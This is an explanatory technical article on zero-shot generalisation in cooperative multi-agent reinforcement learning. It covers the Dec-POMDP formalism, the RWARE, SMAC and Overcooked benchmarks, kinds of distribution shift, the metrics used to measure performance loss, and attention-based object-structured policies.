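# How multi-agent reinforcement learning policies generalise to environments they were not trained in

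## Multi-agent reinforcement learning and the problem of unfamiliar environments

Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) is the branch of machine learning in which several agents, such as warehouse robots or characters in a game, learn by trial and error to act in a shared environment. In the cooperative case, all the agents work for one common reward. Researchers normally train and test such a team in the same simulator, often on the same map. Conditions outside the laboratory are rarely this stable. A warehouse may buy another robot or move its shelves, for example. *A Survey of Progress on Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Open Environment* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found that most work on cooperative teams had kept to simple settings where the important factors stay constant. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Interaction* (Ahmed, Brewitt and colleagues,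 2022) identified the limited ability to cope with even small variations from the training conditions as a key obstacle to wider use of reinforcement learning.

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that rates what happened. Its policy is the rule it learns for choosing its next action from what it has observed. In current systems the policy is usually a neural network, whose weights are adjusted during training. The return is the total reward over one run, or episode, usually with later rewards counting for less: r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where the discount γ lies between 0 and 1. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return in the environment that supplies the rewards, and the objective does not include return in any other environment.

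### Two robots in a warehouse: the Dec-POMDP

The standard model of a cooperative team is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines it by the components below. The right-hand column fills them in for two robots in the Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE). *Shared Experience Actor-Critic for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Christianos, Schäfer and Albrecht, 2020) describes RWARE, a grid-world simulator in which robots carry requested shelves to a goal cell. An empty robot can drive under the shelves, but a loaded one must keep to the corridors. After a delivery, the robot must find a free place for the shelf before picking up another.

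| Component | Meaning | With two robots |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | The members of the team | Robot 1 and robot 2 |
| States, S | All full descriptions of the world, with a probability for each starting state | Where both robots and all shelves are, which way the robots face, which shelves are on request |
| Actions, Aᵢ | What agent i can do at each step | Turn left, turn right, go forward, load or unload, stay |
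| Transition function, T | The probability that the joint action **a** turns state s into state s′ | If both robots drive at the same cell, one gets it and the other stays put |
| Reward function, R | One number for the whole team, given s and **a** | 1 when either robot brings a requested shelf to the goal |
| Observations, Oᵢ | What agent i can perceive | The contents of the 3 × 3 square around robot i |
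| Observation function, O | The probability of each joint observation, given **a** and s′ | Robot 2 shows up in robot 1's square only when it is close by |
| Horizon and discount | How long an episode lasts and how much later rewards count | A fixed number of steps |

Neither robot sees the state, so each has only its history hᵢ, the record of its own observations and actions. Its policy πᵢ(aᵢ | hᵢ) gives the probability of each action given that history. The robots choose their actions independently, so the probability of a joint action is the product of their individual action probabilities.

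A task is one setting in which every entry in the table is specified. Adding a third robot, changing the floor plan or changing the collision rule creates a different Dec-POMDP, and a policy that was optimal in the original is not guaranteed to perform well in the new one. Even a single Dec-POMDP is hard to solve. Two robots with five actions each have 25 joint actions, and ten robots have nearly ten million. In the worst case, the computation needed to find the optimal joint policy grows roughly doubly exponentially, so practical methods use approximations.

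### How a team learns

The simplest approach is independent learning, in which each agent learns as if it were alone. In independent Q-learning, agent i keeps an action value Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ), an estimate of the return that follows if it takes action aᵢ after history hᵢ. After every step it moves the estimate a little towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted value of its best next action:

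Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ← Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) + α [ r + γ max Qᵢ(hᵢ′, a′) − Qᵢ(hᵢ, aᵢ) ]

Here α sets the step size, and the maximum is taken over the next actions a′. Each agent treats its teammates as part of the environment, but they are learning too, so the environment keeps changing and the method may never converge. Amato also points out a problem with ties. If two robots can pass each other by both keeping left or both keeping right, each robot values the two options equally, and nothing in their separate values makes them choose the same option.

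Most current methods instead use centralised training with decentralised execution, which *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the dominant approach to cooperative problems. During training, the algorithm can use any information the simulator provides, including the full state and every agent's observations. Afterwards, each agent acts only on its own history. In one common version, multi-agent proximal policy optimisation (MAPPO), a central network called a critic estimates the team's return, and these estimates guide updates to the individual policies. The agents do not need the critic after training. Amato reports that methods with a central critic often do about as well as independent ones, and sometimes worse, so the extra information does not always help.

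Agents in many teams also share parameters, so a single network serves every agent and learns from all their experience. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Christianos and colleagues (2020) feed the network an identity code along with each agent's observation so that the agents can still behave differently. The code is a row of zeros with a single 1 in the agent's position.

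Value factorisation is the other large family, and its best-known member is QMIX (Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues, 2018). Each agent has its own action values, and during training a mixing network combines them into one value for the team, Q = f(Q₁, …, Qₙ). The mixing network's weights depend on the full state but are never negative, so Q never falls when any Qᵢ rises. If each agent picks the action with its own highest value, the team therefore gets the joint action with the highest Q. Two robots with five actions each can then compare five values apiece instead of searching all 25 combinations. Like a critic, the mixing network is not used after training.

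This restriction prevents QMIX from representing some team values correctly. For example, if a team gains only when exactly one of two robots enters a narrow passage, robot 1 should enter when robot 2 waits and wait when robot 2 enters. A function that always rises with Q₁ cannot reverse its ranking of robot 1's actions in this way. QMIX may still choose a good pair of actions, but it cannot represent the values of all four pairs correctly.

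### Three test beds

RWARE comes in four preset sizes, from 10 × 11 to 16 × 29 cells, and users can also draw their own floor plans, according to its documentation, *Multi-Robot Warehouse (RWARE)*. Rewards are rare because a robot must get a long series of actions right before it earns anything, so the choice of algorithm matters a great deal. On the smallest map with four robots, Papoudakis and colleagues measured a return of 49.4 for MAPPO and 0.3 for QMIX, though QMIX had only a tenth as many training steps. *Communicating Unexpectedness for Out-of-Distribution Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) changes the reward, giving half for delivering a shelf and half for taking it back, so its scores are not directly comparable with those from the standard version.

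The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) is a set of small battles in the video game StarCraft II. In the design by Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge*, 2019), each agent controls one army unit, sees only within a limited radius, and fights alongside its teammates against units controlled by the game's built-in AI. *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual rewards as points for damage, 10 more for each kill and 200 for winning.

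In Overcooked, cooks in a small grid kitchen fetch ingredients, fill a pot, and plate and serve the dish for a shared reward. They have to divide the work and stay out of each other's way. Researchers have used the game to test agents with human partners. Every player can see the whole kitchen in the original, but a later version, OvercookedV2, limits the view and adds random events.

### When the network cannot run

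Suppose a robot's observation describes each of its four nearest neighbours with five numbers: two for relative position, and one each for heading, whether the neighbour is carrying a shelf, and whether that shelf has been requested. In an ordinary network, a first layer of 64 units multiplies these 20 inputs by a table of weights with 64 rows and 20 columns. A fifth neighbour raises the number of inputs to 25, which no longer matches the 20 columns, so the program stops with an error. Leaving the fifth neighbour out of the observation avoids the error, but that neighbour may be the one about to block the robot's way.

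The same problem can occur at the output. A SMAC agent selects enemy units as targets, so a network with one output for each of five enemies cannot attack a sixth. Identity codes also tie the input length to the number of agents. The RWARE observation has 71 numbers, according to *Enhancing Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with State Modelling and Adversarial Exploration* (2025), and because it describes a fixed square of floor, its length doesn't depend on the number of robots. But a shared network trained for four robots also takes a four-number identity code, for 75 inputs in total, and adding a fifth robot would lengthen the code to five numbers, one more than the network accepts.

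A common workaround is to reserve spare slots and fill them with zeros. Papoudakis and colleagues pad this way when agents in one team have observations of different lengths. *Dynamic Sight Range Selection in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does something similar in RWARE, setting cells beyond a robot's sight range to zero. Padding lets the network run, but the network does not learn how to use a slot that was always empty in training. In ordinary gradient training, the change to a first-layer weight is proportional to the input that the weight multiplies. If that input was zero at every training step, the weight still has its random starting value when a neighbour first fills the slot. A network with six slots also cannot take a seventh neighbour. The main alternative is an object-structured observation, which is a variable-size set of feature vectors, one for each visible object.

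### When the network runs and acts badly

If the shelves move but the robots stay the same, the RWARE input still has 71 numbers, so the network can still run. But its actions may be useless, because training rewarded whatever worked on one map.

In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) trained SMAC teams whose policies received only the time step and the agent's identity, so the teams could only play back a memorised schedule. These teams generally did clearly worse than teams with normal observations. But on at least four scenarios MAPPO did equally well without those observations, and training without them failed to find any good policy on only four maps. The researchers also took teams trained normally with QMIX and tried to predict the team value with every feature of the state and observations hidden. For most of an episode, the error was 5 to 10 per cent of the average value.

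The first experiment proves that a memorised schedule was enough to win, but not that normally trained teams had memorised one. The second comes closer to showing this, since it suggests that these teams pass through much the same sequence of situations every time. Either way, training on a fixed map does little to make a network use its observations, and a high win rate on that map does not show whether the network uses them. Ellis and colleagues built a replacement, SMACv2, which draws new team compositions and starting positions for every episode, and blind policies no longer learn to win.

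The standard observation in the RWARE warehouse includes the robot's own location, so a network can memorise moves, such as turning right at a certain cell because the goal lay that way in training. On another floor plan, the same turn leads into a row of shelves. Schäfer, Christianos and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Task Embeddings for Teamwork Adaptation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, therefore removed the map coordinates. Their robots see a 5 × 5 square that turns with the robot, and everything in it is given relative to the robot. A robot can still learn habits that suit the shelf spacing it trained with, so the researchers also varied the height of the shelf blocks between 3 and 10.

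### Why a team is more exposed than a single agent

In a Dec-POMDP, the next state and the next observations both depend on the joint action. If a new floor plan confuses only robot 1, it may stop in a corridor where it should have turned. Robot 2 is in a part of the warehouse that looks just as it did in training, but it now meets a stationary robot that was never there before. Its observation is therefore unfamiliar too, and its next action is less reliable. If it also stops, the robots behind it face the same problem. Unlike a lone agent, a robot in a team can end up in an unfamiliar situation because of another robot's mistake. Larger teams also have more chances to start such a chain. If each of ten robots independently errs on 1 per cent of steps, at least one errs on 9.6 per cent of steps.

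A less visible problem lies in what the agents have learned about each other. Amato shows that the values in independent Q-learning are averages over what an agent's teammates did during training. Robot 1's estimate of the value of entering a corridor therefore depends on how often the other robot gave way during training. If an unfamiliar environment makes the other robot give way less often, the estimate is wrong, even though everything robot 1 can see looks normal.

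The damage depends on how tightly the task ties the agents together. Papoudakis and colleagues include a two-player game in which the best pair of actions earns a reward of 11, but the reward can fall to −30 if just one player switches action. The damage is smaller in RWARE, where a robot sitting idle in a corner deprives the team of its own deliveries and perhaps little else, since another robot can fetch the shelf. By contrast, Christianos and colleagues use a variant of level-based foraging, a grid game about collecting food, in which every agent must lift each item at the same moment, so one lost agent leaves the team with nothing.

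## What can change between training and test, and how the loss is measured

Suppose a team of robots delivers fewer shelves after moving to a new warehouse. The cause may be the floor plan, a floor surface that slows the robots, or a robot from another supplier. Treating the training and test environments as members of one family makes such cases easier to compare. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) does this for single agents with the contextual Markov decision process. Each task has a context c, which can be a random seed, a level number or a list of settings. The context determines the starting states, the transition function, the reward function and the observation function. Only the set of actions stays the same across the family.

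For a team, each context c specifies one Dec-POMDP, M(c). The context can also include the number of agents and the choice of partners, so the set of joint actions can change too. Training draws contexts from one distribution and testing draws them from another. R(π, M(c)) is the expected return of the joint policy π on the task M(c). J(train) is the average of R over the training distribution, and J(test) is its average over the test distribution.

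### Kinds of change

| What changes | Warehouse example | Part of the Dec-POMDP |
|---|---|---|
| Team size | Six robots work where four did before | Agents, and so joint actions and observations |
| Abilities | Two of the robots drive at half speed | Transition function |
| Layout | The shelves stand in longer rows | States and starting probabilities |
| Dynamics | On a wet floor, robots sometimes slide one cell too far | Transition function |
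| Reward | Urgent shelves earn double | Reward function |
| Observation function | Robots see a 3 × 3 square instead of a 5 × 5 one | Observation function |
| Partners | Two robots arrive with policies from another supplier | None for the whole team, but the transition function as each original robot meets it |

A new partner leaves the building and its rules alone, yet for robot 1 it amounts to new dynamics. If robot 2 follows a fixed policy π₂, the probability that robot 1's action a₁ leads to state s′ is

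P(s′ | s, a₁) = Σ P(s′ | s, a₁, a₂) π₂(a₂ | o₂),

summed over robot 2's possible actions a₂. Jing, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, use this formula for pairs of cooks in OvercookedV2. Kirk and colleagues point out the same equivalence but leave multi-agent work out of their survey, because the methods for coping with new partners are so different from the rest.

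Experiments often make several of these changes at once. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) trains three agents among three obstacles (six in three-dimensional tasks), then tests with more of both. With more agents, every method except the one it proposes failed to keep the agents safe. But the map stayed the same size and so became more crowded, which means the test cannot separate the effect of the number of agents and obstacles from the effect of density.

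Layout changes are similarly complicated, because floor plans can differ in many ways at once. *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Deadlock Handling among Autonomous Mobile Robots* (2025) trained robots with PPO, the algorithm behind MAPPO, and tested how well they generalised across layouts. Training on one layout gave a success rate of 34.3 per cent. Adding a second layout with a different structure raised it to 57.9 per cent for the same number of training steps, whereas adding three layouts full of traffic conflicts gave only 9.7 per cent. Each policy came from a single training run, so the differences may be partly due to chance, but the gap between the two additions is large.

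Researchers have studied some of the changes in the table far more than others. Among 55 single-agent environments, Kirk and colleagues counted 42 that vary the states, 29 that vary the observations, 20 that vary the reward and 19 that vary the dynamics. They attribute this to engineering effort. Rearranging objects or changing their colours is easy, while changing the dynamics requires a simulator with adjustable physics. A designer who changes the reward must also find a way to tell the agent the new goal.

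### Inside and outside the training range

Suppose training covers teams of four robots at any speed from 0.5 to 1 metre per second, and teams of four to eight robots at exactly 1 metre per second. Testing six robots at 1 metre per second is then interpolation. Testing eight robots at 0.5 metres per second is a new combination, because training included both values but never together. Testing eight robots at 1.5 metres per second is extrapolation in speed, and testing twelve robots at 1.5 metres per second is extrapolation in both speed and team size.

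Kirk and colleagues call the new combinations combinatorial interpolation. They also define the combinations as points inside the convex hull of the training contexts, the smallest region without dents that contains them all. This narrower definition would exclude eight robots at 0.5. Their example, which uses friction and gravity instead of speed and team size, fits the wider meaning.

These terms work well only for quantities that have an order. Shelf rows can be longer or shorter, but no floor plan lies "between" two unrelated ones. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered quantity to be easiest, followed by new combinations that involve unordered quantities, then extrapolation along an ordered quantity. They expect unordered values that training never included to be hardest. They see no reason to expect standard reinforcement learning to extrapolate correctly. Correct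 extrapolation requires a designer to build in some knowledge about the change or let the policy adapt.

An environment can be unseen without being out of distribution. If the same random generator produces the training and test floor plans, every test plan may be new to the robots but still come from the distribution they trained on. Kirk and colleagues note that holding out a few levels from the training distribution tests little more than whether the policy has memorised the levels it trained on. They still want this to be the field's minimum standard, because much work tests a policy in the same environment it was trained in.

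*DecArena* (2026), a benchmark for large decentralised teams, tests three kinds of change separately. It holds back a tenth of the tasks in its training environments to test teams on unseen but familiar problems. Training uses networks of size 10 and 50, and separate tests use sizes 100, 500 and 1,000. Another test uses a family of network shapes that never appears in training. A single average over all three would hide whether a team had trouble with new tasks, larger networks or new shapes.

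### When the change comes and what the team may do about it

In Kirk and colleagues' definition, the context cannot change during an episode. A robot that breaks down at step 200 therefore fits the definition only if the designer makes the breakdown part of the task, for example with a context that means "robot 3 stops at step 200". Changes during an episode also affect how far a policy can rely on its history. When the floor is slippery from the start, all of a robot's history comes from the slippery floor, but if someone spills water halfway through, the early part comes from a dry floor, and a policy that relies on it will keep braking too late.

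Tests also differ in how much help the team gets in the new environment. In a zero-shot test, the team does no further training. A policy with memory can still use what has happened so far in the episode, so a robot may slow down after skidding once. A few-shot test allows a small amount of further training or experience first. Hu, Hady and colleagues, in *Toward Adaptable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, divide the range more finely. The policy may run unchanged, receive extra information about the task or partner without any change to its weights, be fine-tuned, or be replaced by a new one trained from scratch. A newly trained policy is useful for comparison but does not show that the old one could adapt.

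Extra experience helps only if the policy can use it. Jing and colleagues tested methods that are supposed to improve over several episodes by taking the record of earlier ones as input, without changing the weights. With unseen partners and on unseen layouts, these methods often scored below random baselines, and their scores did not clearly rise as the record grew.

### Two other problems with similar names

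Offline learning trains a policy from a fixed log of past behaviour, with no new trial runs. In this field, "out-of-distribution" usually describes an action that is missing from the log. Suppose no logged robot ever reversed out of a corridor. The value network still estimates a value for reversing, and if the estimate is too high, the policy starts to prefer that move. The robots cannot try it during training, so nothing corrects the mistake. Each update also uses the estimated values of later actions to set the values of earlier ones, which spreads the error. Duan, Zhou and colleagues explain in *Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Global Moderate Generalization* that the problem is worse for teams, because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents and the log covers a shrinking share of them.

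A policy trained on logged data can misjudge actions missing from the logs even if the warehouse never changes. The usual remedy is to keep the policy close to the logged actions, though Duan and colleagues let it move a short distance from them. This can stop a robot from relying on an estimate of the value of reversing that the logs don't support, but it doesn't help if the shelves move.

Non-stationarity arises during training because each agent's teammates are still learning, and it ends when every agent stops updating its policy. An unfamiliar partner is a separate problem, because its policy may be fixed but the team has never trained with it. Jing and colleagues keep each partner fixed during a test because a poor score could otherwise mean either that the agent failed to understand its partner or that the partner kept changing.

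### Hard cases for the object-count line

The best-developed methods for generalisation handle object-count shifts, where the number of objects changes but the kinds of object and the rules stay the same. Non-object shifts are changes that cannot be represented by adding, removing or re-describing listed objects. Going from four robots to six is clearly an object-count shift and a wet floor clearly isn't, but other cases are harder to classify.

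Adding goal tiles is a change in count if the policy's observation lists every visible goal, because a second goal adds another feature vector of a familiar kind. The robots must still learn to pick the nearer goal, which they had no reason to do if training always had just one. If the observation leaves goals out and the robots have memorised where to deliver, the new goal won't affect where they go. If each goal accepts only certain shelves, the reward rule has changed, which is a non-object shift regardless of the number of tiles.

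A shorter sight range is a non-object shift, though it is easily mistaken for a change in count because the list of visible robots gets shorter. The missing robots are still on the floor, which creates a danger that reducing the number of robots would not. If two robots approach each other head-on, each moving one cell per step, they have a little over two steps to react with a range of five cells, but only one with a range of two. During training, an empty list meant that the corridor was clear for five cells, and a policy that still assumes this will drive into robots it cannot see.

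The effect of changing robot speed depends on whether the observation includes speed. If it does, a new speed changes only an object's description. Handling a speed between the trained values is interpolation, and handling one beyond them is extrapolation. If the observation omits speed, the dynamics have changed, and the robots can find out only by observing what happens when they move.

A policy that observes a feature may still not handle new values of it. In *TABX*, Lee, Oh and Lee (2026) built a battle simulator whose agents see the specifications of every unit in view, including its health, speed and attack damage. They trained teams on many random variations and tested them on unseen ones. Average win rates stayed below 50 per cent with new specifications, whereas most methods did much better with new arrangements of terrain such as lava and swamp. Varying health alone during training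 gave much lower win rates than varying speed or damage alone. Lee and colleagues suggest that this is because changes in health affect the difficulty of battles much more. If so, the comparison is a limited measure of generalisation, because a low win rate can also come from a hard battle.

If a robot breaks down mid-episode and someone removes it, the remaining robots face an ordinary object-count shift, except that it happens during the episode. If the broken robot stays where it stopped, it becomes a permanent obstacle in the corridor, but its feature vector may still look like that of a working robot, so the others may wait for it to move. This is more than a change in count unless the observation includes a feature for "broken" and training included some breakdowns.

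### Four ways to measure the loss

Suppose team A earns 10 in training and 7 at test, while team B earns 6 in training and 5 at test. The most any team could earn in the test environment is 8.

| Measure | Definition | Team A | Team B | Better team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute drop | J(train) − J(test) | 3 | 1 | B |
| Relative drop | Absolute drop ÷ J(train) | 30% | 17% | B |
| Normalised return | J(test) ÷ reference score, here 8 | 0.875 | 0.625 | A |
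| Regret | J(best at test) − J(test) | 1 | 3 | A |

The drops compare a team's test return with its own training return, while regret and normalised return compare it with the best return possible in the new environment. Suppose the best possible return in training was 10. Even a perfect team would then have dropped by 2, because the new warehouse is harder, so only 1 of team A's 3 lost points was avoidable. Team B's drop is small mainly because its return was already low in training, where it was 4 below the best possible, and at test it is still 3 below.

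Kirk and colleagues call the absolute drop the generalisation gap, and make the same point with a random policy. Such a policy is equally bad everywhere, so its gap is likely to be zero. They recommend judging methods first by their test performance and using the gap as a secondary measure. The gap is still useful to an operator who needs assurance that a team will perform about as well after installation as it did in the simulator, but A is plainly the better team to run in the new warehouse.

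Another weakness of the relative drop is that it depends on where the reward scale starts. If every episode came with a bonus of 10 points, team A would go from 20 to 17 and its relative drop would halve to 15 per cent, though its behaviour would be identical. The bonus would not change regret, but regret does depend on the size of the rewards. A regret of 10 in a large warehouse with a maximum return of 100 is larger than a regret of 4 in a small one with a maximum of 5, even though the team in the small warehouse has nearly failed. The normalised returns, 0.9 in the large warehouse and 0.2 in the small one, reflect this difference.

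Calculating either regret or the normalised return in the table requires the best achievable score, which is rarely known. Researchers usually substitute the score of a team trained directly on the test task. If that team learns badly, the reference score is too low and the team under test looks better than it should.

*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a collection of games that tests groups of agents with unfamiliar co-players. For each test, the researchers trained agents called exploiters on the test itself for a billion steps to get a rough upper bound on scores, and used random agents to get a rough lower bound. They rescaled all results so that the worst agent scored 0 and the best scored 1. The rescaled scores were sometimes misleading. In more than a dozen tests, the first exploiter did no better than the random agent, which made the ordinary agents'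 scores look too high. In one cooking test, the random agent beat everyone because it stayed out of the way of its competent partners. In a game called Coins, the random agent lost so heavily that every other agent appeared to do well, although none of them had learned to cooperate.

For teams, measured generalisation also depends on whether the score rewards partial success. *Certifying cooperation* (Molinghen, Charels and Lenaerts, 2026) used a grid world in which agents must reach exits past deadly laser beams. An agent can safely block a beam of its own colour to let the others through, but it gets no reward for doing so. The paper translated the rules into logical formulae and used a solver to check whether every winning run on a layout, within a set number of steps, had to include such help. On unseen layouts that agents could solve without helping each other, training on 500 layouts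 instead of one raised the average share of agents reaching an exit from 0.308 to 0.810, and the share of episodes in which the whole team succeeded reached 0.788. On layouts that required help, the average share of agents reaching an exit was up to 0.294, but the whole team succeeded in at most 0.004 of episodes. A return that rewards each exit would suggest modest generalisation on those layouts, although the teams almost never completed the task.

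### What the benchmarks vary and leave fixed

| Benchmark | What differs at test | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| SMACv2, from Ellis and colleagues | Unit types and starting positions, drawn from the training distribution | Team sizes within a scenario, probability of each unit type, rules |
| Melting Pot 2.0, from Agapiou and colleagues | Co-players | Layout, objects and physics |
| TABX, from Lee and colleagues | Unit specifications, terrain or opponents' skill | Combat rules and available actions |
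| ICRL4AHT, from Jing and colleagues | Partners in one track, kitchen layouts in the other | Two-player teams and cooking rules |
| Laser layouts, from Molinghen and colleagues | Layouts, sorted by whether they require cooperation | Rules for lasers and exits |

SMACv2 is often the first choice for testing generalisation in cooperative teams, but it does not test policies in out-of-distribution environments. Each battle draws its units from three types, with the same probabilities in training and at test. A team may face a mix and arrangement of units it has never seen, but the generator could have produced the same battle during training. The benchmark is still hard. The teams that Ellis and colleagues trained won about half their battles on evenly matched maps and very few when 20 units faced 23. These results show how difficult it is to learn one policy for a varied set of battles, but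 they give little evidence of how a policy would perform if that set changed.

Melting Pot changes only the co-players between training and test. It has more than 50 games and more than 250 tests, and agents can train in each game's physical environment without limit. In some tests the trained agents outnumber the unfamiliar players, and in others they are a minority that must adapt to those players' habits. The main score is the average return of the trained agents alone, because the total return of all players is always zero in a purely competitive game. In most of the games, players have partly conflicting interests, so the results do not apply directly to teams with one shared reward.

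Molinghen and colleagues argue that research on multi-agent generalisation has mostly varied whom the agents play with and rarely what the task requires of them. Generators that do vary the task often don't check that it requires cooperation. POGEMA checks that each agent, considered separately, has a path to its target. MEAL, which builds Overcooked kitchens, checks that each cook could prepare and deliver a dish alone, and the Overcooked Generalisation Challenge accepts any kitchen that has some joint solution. A team can therefore score well in many of these environments without working together. The newer suites in the table cover layouts and abilities better, and ICRL4AHT makes its partner test stricter by training with learned partners and testing with hand-written ones. But none of the five tests changes the reward rule or the agents' sensors.

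Even on a single benchmark, results can depend on choices that seem minor. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (2026) reports that QMIX's lead over VDN, a simpler method that adds up the agents' individual values, disappeared in a re-analysis on a commonly used selection of 6 of SMAC's 14 maps. It also describes an agent in a football simulator that learned to beat a frozen copy of an earlier agent but then played poorly against the game's built-in opponent. In Melting Pot, the ranking of the three main algorithms changed between the first and second versions. Agapiou and colleagues think this happened mainly because the new winner had gained a reward-rescaling component that one of its rivals already had.

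Ellis and colleagues cite a review by Gorsane and colleagues (2022), which found that papers at leading conferences most often used only one benchmark, and that some picked favourable scenarios within it. If many groups tune their methods to the same few maps, the whole field can overfit to them even when each paper is careful. Generating levels at random only partly solves this problem. Kirk and colleagues point out that researchers cannot change one factor at a time if a seed is the generator's only control, and recommend combining random generation with adjustable settings.

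Hu and colleagues found that papers often claim generalisation without making clear whether the policy ran unchanged, received extra information or was trained further. They ask researchers to report five things: the original conditions, the new conditions, the one factor that changed, the adaptation allowed, and the measure of success. For example, researchers might report that policies trained in a team of four warehouse robots ran in a team of six on the same floor plan, with no further training, and made 80 per cent as many deliveries as policies trained in a team of six from the start.

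## Observations built as lists of objects

An object-structured observation describes every object with the same features. The network applies the same weights to each description, so the number of descriptions can vary. This allows a network trained with four robots to run in a team of six, which is not possible with an ordinary first layer.

### The Dec-POMDP with objects

An environment contains a set of objects, E. Each object e has a feature vector sᵉ of d numbers, which may give its position, its type and whether it is carrying a shelf. The state is the set of all these vectors, s = {sᵉ | e ∈ E}. Some objects are agents, whose actions the policies choose. The others, such as shelves or enemy units, follow the rules of the environment. *ADAPT* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, AAAI 2026) calls this model an object-centric Dec-POMDP.

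The mask μ(a, e) is 1 if agent a can see object e and 0 otherwise. Agent a observes the set oᵃ = {sᵉ | e ∈ E, μ(a, e) = 1}. Transitions, the shared reward and the discount work as in any other Dec-POMDP. With two robots and three shelves, for example, the state has five vectors and the mask has two rows of five entries. If robot 1 can see everything except the last shelf, its row is 1, 1, 1, 1, 0. A third robot would add one vector to the state and one row and one column to the mask, but the length of each vector, d, would stay the same.

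Implementations vary. In *SPECTra* (Park, Seong and Ko, 2025), for example, each agent's observation describes the other objects from that agent's viewpoint, and separate first layers process the agent itself, its allies and its enemies. All versions assume that everything relevant to a decision appears among some object's features, which may not hold for conditions such as a wet floor.

### Attention over three objects and over five

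The later layers of the network still need an input of fixed size, so something has to condense the list into one vector. Deep Sets, a design from 2017, passes each feature vector through the same small network φ, adds up the results, and passes the total through another network ρ:

f(X) = ρ(φ(x₁) + φ(x₂) + … + φ(xₙ))

Doubling the number of neighbours about doubles the total, so ρ may receive larger inputs than it ever did in training. *Centralized Permutation Equivariant Policy for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) therefore uses the mean, which it reports generalises better across team sizes. However, the mean doesn't preserve the number of objects, so two identical enemies give the same mean as four.

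Attention computes a weighted average, with weights that depend on the features. The network multiplies the agent's own feature vector by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies every object's vector by the matrices W_K and W_V to get a key and a value for each object. An object's score is the dot product of the query and that object's key, divided by √h, where h is the length of the query. The softmax function turns the scores z into positive weights that sum to 1, wⱼ = exp(zⱼ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ). The output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight.

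If each object has six features and h is 64, then W_Q, W_K and W_V each have 6 rows and 64 columns, regardless of the number of objects.

| Quantity | Shape with 3 objects | Shape with 5 objects |
|---|---|---|
| Feature vectors, X | 3 × 6 | 5 × 6 |
| Query of robot 1 | 1 × 64 | 1 × 64 |
| Keys, XW_K | 3 × 64 | 5 × 64 |
| Values, XW_V | 3 × 64 | 5 × 64 |
| Scores and weights | 1 × 3 | 1 × 5 |
| Output: weights times values | 1 × 64 | 1 × 64 |

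In the last row, a 1 × 5 row of weights multiplies a 5 × 64 table of values. The result is 1 × 64, a size that does not depend on the number of objects. Most networks run several such computations, called heads, side by side and join their outputs.

Suppose the three objects have scores of 1, 2 and 0. The softmax gives them weights of 0.24, 0.67 and 0.09. Two more objects then arrive, a visible one with a score of 1 and a hidden one with a score of 3. The mask replaces the hidden object's score with −∞, and because exp(−∞) is 0, its weight is exactly 0. The four visible objects get weights of 0.20, 0.53, 0.07 and 0.20. Without the mask, the hidden object would have had the largest weight, 0.59.

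If the hidden object's row were filled with zeros, as in padding, the object would still take some weight from the visible objects. Its key would be all zeros, so its score would be 0, and exp(0) is 1. The example also shows why a network that accepts more objects may not act well among them. The second object's weight fell from 0.67 to 0.53, although nothing about that object had changed.

### What a network gains by ignoring order

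A list puts the robots on a warehouse floor in an order, even though the group itself has none. Let X be a matrix with one row per object, and let P be any matrix that reorders those rows. A function f is permutation invariant if f(PX) = f(X), meaning that reordering the objects leaves the output unchanged. It is permutation equivariant if f(PX) = Pf(X), meaning that reordering the objects reorders the outputs in the same way.

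The attention output in the example is invariant, because the weights and the values change places together and their weighted sum stays the same. In self-attention, every object has its own query and therefore its own output vector, and the result is equivariant. To see this, let S(X) = XW_Q W_Kᵀ Xᵀ / √h be the table of all scores, so that f(X) = softmax(S(X)) XW_V. Reordering the objects reorders both the rows and the columns of the table, which gives S(PX) = P S(X) Pᵀ. The softmax treats each row separately and does not depend on the order within it, so

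f(PX) = P softmax(S(X)) Pᵀ P XW_V = P f(X),

because PᵀP is the identity matrix.

Ignoring the order of objects can make learning much easier. Hao, Hao and colleagues (2023) point out in *Boosting Multiagent Reinforcement Learning via Permutation Invariant and Permutation Equivariant Networks* that m objects have m! possible orders, all carrying the same information. Five objects have 120 orders, and ten have about 3.6 million. A network sensitive to order has to learn from experience that these orders are equivalent. The problem remains even if the simulator always lists the robots in the same order, because robots 2 and 3 can swap places and produce a different list for the same arrangement.

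In *Permutation Invariant Policy Optimization for Mean-Field Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2021) proved that if swapping agents never affects the reward or the transitions, at least one optimal policy is permutation invariant, so nothing is lost by searching only among such policies. They also showed that the number of cases to distinguish then grows polynomially with the number of agents instead of exponentially. For instance, ten robots that can each be in one of four zones have 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint positions if their identities matter, but 286 if only the number of robots in each zone matters.

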